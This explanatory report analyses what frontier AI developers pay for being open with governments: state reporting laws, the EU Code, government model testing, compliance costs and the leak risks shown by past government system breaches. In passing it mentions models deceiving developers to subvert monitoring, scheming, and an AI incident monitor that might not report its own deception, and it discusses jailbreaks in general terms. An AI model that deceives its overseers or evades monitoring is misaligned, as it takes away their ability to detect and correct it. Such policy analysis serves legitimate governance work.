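# What it costs frontier AI developers to be open with governments: leaks, regulation and the effect on rivals

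## What do frontier AI developers tell governments, and why might it cost them?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies test their models before releasing them and also use them internally, so they usually know about a dangerous ability or a serious malfunction before outsiders do. Governments in the United States and Europe at first asked developers to share some of this knowledge, and since 2025 they have begun to require it.

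Government-facing transparency means giving information to public authorities, whether or not the public sees it, through reports, testing access, interviews or whistleblowers. The information includes accounts of safety incidents, the company's internal risk assessments, and the results of dangerous-capability tests, which examine how far a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act outside its developer's control. In Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislature explained why it wanted such information. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, legislators found that timely incident reports let public authorities monitor and respond to emerging risks, and that voluntary reporting by developers had been too inconsistent to protect the public.

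This openness may hurt the developer in several ways. Reports take staff time, and they may leak. Legislators may respond to them with regulation, or an agency may intervene in some other way. And once one company has shown that a reporting practice works, a government can more easily impose it on that company's rivals, which might help or hurt the company that went first. The size of these harms matters to governments too, because a developer that expects to be worse off for being open has reason to volunteer less information and to read its legal duties narrowly.

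### Disclosure to a government and publication

SB 53 requires both public and confidential disclosure. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from both documents. Incident reports and assessments of the company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The news organisation CalMatters (2025) described the law's transparency measures as stopping short of full public visibility.

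Public and confidential disclosures carry different risks. A published document reaches rivals, customers, journalists and foreign governments at the same time. A confidential report reaches a few officials, and it harms the developer only if they leak it, pass it on or act on it. But unlike ordinary readers, officials can fine a company, restrict its exports or draft a bill.

Some documents go to both the public and the government. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, developers have 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

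### The channels in late 2026

California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026 (amended text: New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they brought it into line with SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026; text as passed by the state senate: Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

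The EU AI Act sets developers' duties, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation organisation METR. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026.

Two government bodies also test models by agreement with developers. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI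 the AI agency we need* notes that, like the American body, it lacks direct regulatory powers.

| Channel | Who tells whom | Incidents | Other information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Large developers: summaries of risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | AGORA |
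| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Large developers: the same summaries, plus a statement of owners and contacts every two years | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | Frontier developers to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Large developers: the same summaries, a disclosure statement, a redacted annual audit report | Illinois General Assembly |
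| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories to the European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Follow-up reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution | Kodama and Chen |
| CAISSI | Developers that agree, to the US Commerce Department | No legal deadline | Access to unreleased models | Financial Express |
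| UK AISI | Developers that agree, to the British government | No legal deadline | Access to models for testing | Transformer |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They cover models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

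The urgent deadlines apply to a critical safety incident, and all three statutes define that term in the same four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
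- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow, and only the last part covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and no injury followed, the developer would not owe any of the three states an incident report under the first part. The EU Code treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days to report it. An alarming test result is not an incident either. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Californian law does not require companies to report a specific and substantial danger, as such, to the Office of Emergency Services. The state learns of a dangerous-capability result more slowly, through the periodic summaries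 if the result concerns internal use, or through the transparency report when the model comes out. Developers therefore have the most discretion over when to disclose the kind of information that worries governments most.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be well before it has finished investigating. A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. The text that the state senate passed gives January 2027 for the disclosure statement and January 2028 for the framework and the audits, but no separate date for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)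 lists incident reports among the duties that begin in January 2028.

One bad event could therefore oblige a developer to notify five public bodies: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the European AI Office. The state laws could reduce this duplication through a form of safe harbour, a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Each law allows a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own to be designated, and a developer that meets that standard then counts as compliant. This helps only if there is a federal standard to designate, and federal arrangements remain mostly voluntary. That may change. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that President Trump set up in October 2026, has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's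 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

Fines for withholding required information are small relative to developers' revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The leading developers earn far more than that threshold. If openness would cause a developer serious harm in other ways, the fines alone give it little reason to be open.

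European duties go further than American ones. They apply from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and follow-up reports must analyze the root causes and the chain of events. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to Meta. Kodama and Chen cite the Commission's guidelines, under which a developer that has not signed must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office understands its practices less well.

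### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing lets a government examine a model directly, which written reports do not allow. It also involves fewer rules for both the developer and the government. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings.

The government's handling of test findings changed while the agreements were in force. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed from its website a section on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to transfer three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. By November, the unit's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House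 office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which cites two former government officials. A developer that agreed to share a model with a technical standards body may find that the officials in charge of testing answer, at least informally, to the White House. Developers take on this uncertainty when they sign, because a contract with the unit can't settle who will run it a year later.

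Developers also benefit from openness, because government testers can find flaws before a model is released. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. Funding probably explains part of the difference. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

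*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed closer contact than any of these channels involves. It recommended that a US agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as agencies do in nuclear security and aviation. It also recommended a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, and auditors who would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Interviews and resident auditors would let officials learn things that a company had not chosen to write down. A company worried about what officials might do with its information would presumably find them harder to accept than a quarterly summary.

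### The 2024 exchange about costs

Almost a year before California enacted SB 53, a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, covered most of the costs of being open with governments. The exchange took place under an October 2024 post by Stein-Perlman (2024). *What AI companies should do* listed safety measures that a responsible company should adopt without waiting for its competitors, because the gain in safety would justify the loss in competitiveness. Stein-Perlman asked companies to inform policymakers about AI capabilities and, as evidence improved, about the risk that models would scheme, meaning that they would appear safe while subverting safety measures. He was more cautious about channels for employees to raise concerns outside the company. He wrote that some forms were costly and that the benefits were smaller at a more responsible company, so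 he did not confidently recommend that such a company adopt them alone.

The comments under Stein-Perlman's post include a more general argument for this caution. A company that knows it will reliably act responsibly does not need unilateral transparency to make it behave well, and some forms of transparency have downsides. On this view, the more responsible a company seems, the more sympathetic outsiders should be if it decides, after careful thought, not to disclose more.

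One commenter, here called the advocate, accepted this in principle but doubted that it mattered in practice, since no existing company had earned that much trust. The advocate also thought the burdens were overstated. A company already plans to collect most of what a report on dangerous capabilities would contain, a whistleblower mechanism is easy to maintain, and even a programme of government interviews would take little time. In the advocate's view, a company mainly risked losing its freedom from regulation, because a government that understood how dangerous people in the industry expected AI to become might decide to regulate. But the advocate argued that if one responsible company adopted a practice and spoke well of it, the government would have a proof of concept and would meet less resistance when it imposed the practice on the rest.

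The reply was that costs depend on the type of transparency. It granted that telling one part of the government would take few hours, and that a better-informed government was probably a good thing. But it gave five reasons for thinking that safety regulation was not the main cost:

- companies would prefer to keep their flexibility;
- an informed government might act in ways unrelated to safety, for example by merging the companies into a national programme to advance AI faster;
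- whistleblower rules strong enough to matter could let information leak, while purely internal channels avoid leaks and have almost no force against the company as a whole;
- public discussion of threats could damage a company's reputation;
- a company that disagreed with outside inspectors about safety might find that the disagreement caused it trouble later.

The advocate then conceded that public statements could harm a company immediately, although secrecy could also damage its reputation, and that sharing information with a government could make a leak more likely, especially if the government's security was poor. The advocate still thought regulation was the main cost, but with less confidence, and edited the original comment to call it one of the most noteworthy costs.

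Neither side offered figures, and the exchange is mainly useful for showing where they disagree. One crux is how much harm leaks would do. The advocate argued that governments don't need a company's algorithmic secrets, and that a leaked test result or capability forecast would do little damage except by prompting demands for more oversight. If that is right, leaks would hurt developers mainly by leading to more regulation. The advocate is wrong if rivals could learn from a leaked result which abilities are within reach, or if attackers could learn which safeguards fail.

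The case for sparing trustworthy companies relies on what a company knows about itself, a weakness that the commenters only partly drew out. A government does not share that knowledge, and an irresponsible company can make the same claim. The case also leaves out the benefit on which the advocate relied. Disclosure by a trustworthy company could make it easier to bind less trustworthy ones, even if it did nothing to improve that company's own conduct.

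California law has since required companies to report critical safety incidents. Companies still choose whether to give CAISI a model before release, whether to tell officials promptly about a dangerous-capability result, and how far to let employees speak to officials beyond what the law protects. The 2024 arguments still apply to those choices.

### The possible costs

The exchange and the laws that followed it yield seven possible costs to a developer:

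1. Effort. Staff must write reports, judge quickly whether an event qualifies, and support outside testers, and a release may have to wait for them.
2. Information leakage, the passing of disclosed information to unintended recipients such as rivals, foreign states or the press. The state laws try to limit it with confidentiality clauses.
3. Loss of control over what employees disclose. A whistleblower decides what to tell officials, and the law may bar the company from retaliating.
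4. Regulatory pull, the tendency of a disclosure to make new safety rules more likely. New York and Illinois have provided a direct path for it, since the annual reports that their agencies must write from incident data are also to recommend changes to the law. A use restriction, a legal bar on using reported information for purposes such as regulating or penalising the reporter, would narrow that path.
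5. Other government action, from export controls to absorption into a national programme, together with the loss of flexibility that comes from having officials who know the company's plans.
6. Damage to reputation, and disputes with inspectors who judge a model less safe than its developer does.
7. A worse position against rivals. The demonstration effect, by which one developer's compliance shows that a requirement is workable and so makes it easier to impose on others, could turn this cost into a gain. A first mover, the developer that adopts a practice before the law or its rivals do, may profit from raising rivals' costs if the resulting rule burdens competitors more than itself. It may also suffer from a ratchet effect, in which the government tightens its demands on a firm that has shown it can meet the present ones.

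## How much staff time, money and delay does reporting take?

In the 2024 exchange, the advocate expected a report on dangerous capabilities to be a small burden, because a company already plans to collect most of what it would contain. This argument is strongest for writing the report and weaker for running the tests that supply the results. It does not cover the time a developer may spend waiting for government testers before a release.

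### The Commerce Department's estimate

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a permanent reporting rule for AI developers (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would cover any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. These companies would notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then send them questions about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws. Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an answer.

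BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), a trade association's reply to the proposal, divided the total by 15 and got 333 hours per company, or about two months of one employee's time. CCIA objected that this "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. CCIA had an interest in a lighter rule and gave no figure of its own. BIS had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so CCIA could perhaps have asked the companies that answered it how many hours it took.

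The estimate may still have been low. BIS expected at most fifteen companies to report, and if only five had to, the same total of 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours each. No one could know how much BIS would ask, because, as LawAI pointed out, the rule did not limit the questions to the topics it listed.

Even with a large error, the paperwork would still be cheap for these companies. The table below uses a 2,000-hour working year and a rate of $500 an hour, which is deliberately high for work that salaried staff would mostly do. It compares the cost with annual revenue of $500 million, above which the state laws impose their heavier duties, and $47 million, the most a company could earn and still count as a small business in the BIS analysis.

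| Assumption | Hours per company per year | Full-time staff | Cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $47 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS total, 15 companies | 333 | 0.2 | $0.17 million | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| BIS total, 5 companies | 1,000 | 0.5 | $0.5 million | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Ten times the BIS total, 15 companies | 3,333 | 1.7 | $1.7 million | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Thirty times the BIS total, 15 companies | 10,000 | 5 | $5 million | 1% | 10.6% |

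*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. It also reports that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Spending 333 hours on reporting would cost less than 0.2% of that amount.

Nobody has had the chance to check the estimate against experience. The rule rested on an October 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. O'Keefe and Frazier still described the rule as a proposal in January 2026.

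### California's figures

California's official cost figures for SB 53 cover the state's own spending. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis, *SB 53* (August 2025), says the state Justice Department expects to spend $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. They would receive and review incident reports, investigate, publish summaries and enforce the law.

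Those numbers are for an earlier draft, which would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General and, from 2030, to hire an auditor every year. The final bill moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the final vote in September, still repeats the Justice Department's figures. Neither analysis estimates what developers would spend.

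On developers' costs, the floor analysis includes a claim by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Perault, who opposes most disclosure mandates, describes current practice in much the same way in *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault notes that many developers already publish system cards, which describe how a model works and how the company trained it, and that Anthropic publishes a policy on its safety and security practices.

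Perault also identifies a cost that the sponsors left out. When a law punishes inaccurate or incomplete disclosures, making sure a document contains no errors can be much more expensive than producing it. SB 53 punishes false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that used to publish a system card once its researchers were satisfied will now want lawyers to read it too. Short deadlines for reporting incidents add another expense, because someone must always be available to judge whether an event qualifies. The claim that developers already have the information is mostly true, but it doesn't account for the checking and the standby staff. Both would fit within the higher rows of the table.

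### Paying for the tests

Regulation becomes expensive when it changes what a company does. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. One of their examples of a substantive cost is nuclear power, where quality rules have raised the price of a plant's concrete by an estimated 23% and its steel by an estimated 41%.

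*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares ways of making AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse. It rates government-enforced standards, backed by inspections, audits and quarterly risk reports, as likely to give the most security and burden the industry most, with self-regulation likely to give the least of both. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, so they do not show how much of the burden would come from the reports and how much from the security measures.

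The Commerce proposal and SB 53 both mainly create administrative work. The proposal covered the results of any red-team tests a company had run but did not require new ones. Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own methods and describes them.

Testing does cost the developer money, however. Measuring whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon still depends heavily on human experts, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, who think a large firm could manage this expense but a small one might find it prohibitive. Whether a reporting law adds to the expense depends on how much testing the company would have done without it. SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company promised a costly test when competition was mild, it must therefore keep paying for that test or publicly revise the framework, even if its rivals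 have stopped testing. The law raises that company's testing costs even though it does not mention the test.

### Waiting for government testers

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, but it does not require official approval for the release. A late report could delay a launch, though the company controls how quickly it writes one. A developer that has agreed to let the US Commerce Department's testers or UK AISI examine a model before release has less control over timing, because the testers set their own pace and have limited staff.

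Delaying a release by even a few days could cost a developer more than a year of paperwork does. Suppose that a new model would increase a developer's revenue by 10%. If the company earns $500 million a year, each week of delay postpones about $1 million of revenue, roughly six times the cost of 333 hours of reporting at $500 an hour. A company that earns $10 billion a year would have about $19 million postponed each week, although its report takes no longer to write. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the new model, and larger if they went to a rival whose model was already on sale.

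In US environmental review, delay probably costs large projects far more than the paperwork does. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that put the cost of a statement at between $250,000 and $2 million, and the average time to complete one at 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. AI testing is only partly comparable, because an agency can't lawfully skip the statement, whereas a developer has no legal duty to act on what the Commerce Department's testers find.

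A developer can also reduce the wait by giving the government an early version while its own staff are still testing, but that version may change before release. If government testers find a serious flaw, as UK AISI has done in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the time spent on repairs is hard to attribute to openness. Without the government's test, the company might have had to fix the same flaw after release, with customers already using the model.

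### Do reporting rules favour large companies?

The cost of a report is mostly fixed. A company with 20 employees needs about as long to describe a test as one with 20,000, but it has far less revenue to pay for the work. In the last row of the table, 10,000 hours of work cost one company 1% of its revenue and the other more than 10%.

Perault bases his case against current disclosure proposals on this difference. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers and a policy team that can persuade regulators to adopt a convenient version of the rules. A startup may not have a general counsel, and its engineers would have to stop working on the product to gather data for reports. Different requirements in each state would multiply the work. Over time, he argues, startups would fall behind and the AI market would become more concentrated. He concludes that governments should adopt a mandate only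 if its public benefits clearly outweigh the burden on startups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and gains when they face fewer obligations, a stake that the article does not mention.

Perault also raises a legal objection. American courts can strike down compelled commercial disclosures that are "unduly burdensome", and he cites a federal appeals ruling that applied constitutional limits even to information that only the government would see. On this view, the hours a report takes could affect whether courts uphold a reporting law.

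As an alternative, he proposes "AI Model Facts", a short fact sheet for each new base model. It would give the model's release date, training data cutoff and supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service and perhaps scores on standard benchmarks. Any company could fill this in cheaply, and startups would save money, because it leaves out the information that governments have been asking for. It includes nothing about dangerous capabilities or incidents, and only the benchmark scores concern what a model can do.

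The size thresholds address the worry about startups more directly. A startup that builds on someone else's model will fall far below the state laws' computing threshold, and the revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties. BIS used the same reasoning to conclude that its rule would not significantly affect small businesses. Mitch and colleagues recommend that a regime fit its demands to each company's risk and capacity, a general principle they call proportionality.

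Thresholds do not protect every startup. A developer that passes SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a limited transparency report and report critical safety incidents even if it has little revenue, although the Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies. These duties could fall on a young company that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing. The number of such companies may grow, because a training run of that size will cost less each year as computing power gets cheaper. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by also requiring a training cost above $100 million. SB 53's revenue test exempts low-revenue developers only from the heavier duties.

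O'Keefe and Frazier observe that thresholds mainly ensure that the companies paying for compliance are well funded, and do not directly limit how much those companies pay.

### Could AI systems do the work?

O'Keefe and Frazier disagree about how strictly to regulate AI in general, but both expect AI to make compliance cheaper. They think AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, will take over much of the work. An agent could follow changes in the law, watch for incidents, run standard safety tests, draft and file a transparency report, and answer a regulator's questions. If the rules stayed the same, each of these tasks would become cheaper as agents improved.

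O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose what they call an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a safety rule now, but the rule would take effect only once automated tools could handle compliance at an acceptable price. Their example is a ban on exporting the weights of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, for at most $10,000 per model. All the numbers are placeholders. The trigger would help small companies most, since it limits the price of compliance for everyone. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge its main danger, which is that models might become able to help engineer pathogens before any tool can detect that ability cheaply, so the ban would come too late.

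They also name costs that automation would not remove. Some red-teaming consists of people trying to outwit a model, so automating it would defeat its purpose. Software cannot guard a data centre. If a law required developers to hold back a model's weights for six months, AI agents could not shorten that delay.

Automation would therefore save the most on writing reports, which is already the cheapest part for a large developer, and would not shorten a fixed waiting period. Reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its developer. If the agent that watches for incidents is itself a frontier model, the developer could hardly rely on it to report its own deception, or that of a close copy, so the developer would still have to pay people or build separate systems to check.

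## How could information given to a government leak, and what would a leak cost?

Once a developer has sent a report to an agency, the developer can't control how well the agency protects it. The damage from a leak would depend mostly on what the report contains. In the 2024 exchange on LessWrong, the advocate of openness argued that governments don't need a company's algorithmic secrets, and that a leak of what they do need would do little damage. That argument roughly holds for the state reporting laws, but some officials now want more than reports.

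### Which information is dangerous to share?

The table below ranks five kinds of information by how much a leak would probably hurt the developer, starting with the worst. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these harms.

| Information | Who could use it | Harm to the developer | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Rivals, foreign states, criminals | Loss of what the company spent most to create | Until newer models overtake the stolen one |
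| Details of working attacks or jailbreaks | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Misuse, urgent repairs, bad publicity | Until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Safeguard weaknesses in general terms | Skilled attackers | The same, but less likely | Until the developer strengthens the safeguard |
| Dangerous-capability results | Rivals, journalists, legislators | A shorter lead, bad publicity, calls for regulation | Mostly until the model's release |
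| Capability forecasts | Rivals, investors, journalists | Hints about plans, embarrassment if wrong | Until events overtake the forecast |

Model weights are the most sensitive information because a thief can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't recall a stolen copy. Training methods are also very valuable, since a rival could use them for its own next model.

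A jailbreak is a way to get round a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that criminals could use a published jailbreak to extract dangerous information before the developer patches the model. They also say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so a leak does most of its damage before the fix. A general description is safer to share, because an attacker who reads it still has to find prompts that work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar distinction in proposing that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix.

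One study combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. This suggests that leaking one more jailbreak would add little to what attackers could already do with those two models. A leak would matter more for a model with few known jailbreaks.

A leaked jailbreak can also hurt people other than the developer. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a leaked report about one company's model could help someone attack another's. And if a criminal used a leaked jailbreak to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on the people attacked. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm from such a leak.

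California, New York and Illinois ask for incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, which mostly belong in the lower rows. Testers may need more. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads this as putting a pre-release copy in federal hands. But the order only says "access", which a company might also provide by letting testers query the model on its own servers, leaving the government with no weights to steal. The EU AI Act goes further in one respect. When the European Commission evaluates a model, it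 can request access by technical means that include source code.

Cyber defenders need details too. An agency has to know which flaws a model found before it can patch them, and a high score on a hacking test doesn't tell it that. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to validate software flaws and distribute patches. A thief who broke into it before the patches went out could use those flaws to attack. The advocate's claim is strongest for legislators and emergency planners, who can do much of their work with results and forecasts.

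### Could a leaked result help rivals or attackers?

A leaked result might speed up rivals even if it includes no technical detail. If a developer finds that its unreleased model can carry out long research projects alone, a competitor that learns this knows the goal is reachable. It can move staff to that research sooner, and it can raise money more easily because investors have evidence that the research can succeed. If the leak includes information about how the developer got the result, the competitor also avoids some dead ends.

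The main counterargument is that leading developers already compete about as hard as they can, so news of a rival's milestone would not make them work much harder. People in the industry and their investors often know roughly what competitors have achieved, because staff talk and change jobs. A determined foreign state may also spy on the company directly, in which case withholding information from the government would protect little. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, for example, even though most of Congress did not know about its work.

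Both sides may be right about different reports. From "The model passed our threshold for expert-level help with cyberattacks", a rival would learn little that it wouldn't learn at launch a few weeks later, since developers already publish many such results in system cards. From "The score doubled after we changed the training data in this way", a rival would learn a method, so that report belongs in the top row. A developer can usually report the first without the second. Officials checking whether a test was thorough will ask how the company ran it, but they seldom need to know how the company trained the model.

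A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. California receives summaries of this internal use, and if one leaked, rivals could learn something they would not otherwise have learned for a long time. These summaries are probably the most commercially sensitive documents that the state laws require, even though they contain no weights or code.

If a company earns $10 billion a year and a new model adds 10% to that until a rival matches it, each week of lead is worth about $19 million. A week's delay would cost the same amount. A leak that let a rival catch up two and a half weeks sooner would cost about $50 million, but one that only confirmed what rivals already suspected would cost almost nothing.

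A leak could also harm safety. A developer that is far ahead can more easily delay a release to fix a problem, and a leak that shortened its lead would make the delay harder to justify to investors. This argument is weaker than the commercial one because it is uncertain whether developers would use a longer lead to improve safety.

Attackers would mainly use a leaked result to identify the model most worth jailbreaking or stealing. Ordinary criminals can't use an unreleased model unless someone gives or sells them access, so knowing the result early helps them little. A foreign intelligence service that might be able to steal the weights would benefit more.

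### Intrusions into government systems

Hackers have repeatedly broken into systems where governments keep information about companies. One such system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, is among the closest precedents for AI reporting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used it to collect information from chemical plants. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, plants that held enough of a dangerous chemical had to report how much they had and how they stored it. High-risk plants also had to assess their own vulnerabilities and submit a security plan, which could describe their fences, alarms and cybersecurity controls. An AI developer's report on weaknesses in its safeguards would be the equivalent of these documents.

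An intruder had access to the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024. CISA (2024) told the affected companies in a letter that the intruder had installed a webshell, a program that lets an outsider run commands, on a remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. Its investigators found no evidence that anyone had taken data or moved beyond the device. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA could not rule out theft and had notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

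The tool still held submissions going back to June 2007, even though Congress had let the reporting programme lapse in July 2023. Companies were therefore at risk from reports they no longer had to file. CISA had no contact details for the workers the companies had submitted for terrorist screening, so it asked the companies to notify those people or supply their addresses, without compensation. The letter was dated 20 June 2024, almost five months after the intrusion. A developer that learned of a leaked jailbreak that late might have left it unfixed all that time.

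In 2020, hackers stole documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was assessing Covid-19 vaccines at the time. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) reported that the attackers had accessed Pfizer and BioNTech's documents on EMA's server. The two companies said that their own systems were intact. In January 2021, EMA reported that stolen documents had appeared online, including confidential emails about its vaccine evaluations. The attackers had altered some of these emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The security firm Yarix found a forum post containing more than 33 megabytes of files (RAPS, *Cyberattack*, 2021). Press reports listed in CCDCOE's cyber incident database, under *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, blamed Russian and Chinese hackers.

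Two vaccines still received EU authorisation in late December and early January despite the theft, according to EMA's update. The altered emails are more worrying for AI developers. Someone who stole a test report from a government testing body could raise a score before publishing it, making a model look more dangerous than it was. The developer might then have to publish the genuine report to prove the leaked one was false.

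The case with the clearest financial figures is the 2016 hack of EDGAR, the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019) reports that hackers took thousands of draft or test filings, some with unannounced company earnings. According to the SEC, traders used the figures to buy and sell shares before at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016, and made at least $4.1 million. That is about $26,000 per release. Most of the loss fell on the investors who traded with them, and the information lost its value once each company published its results.

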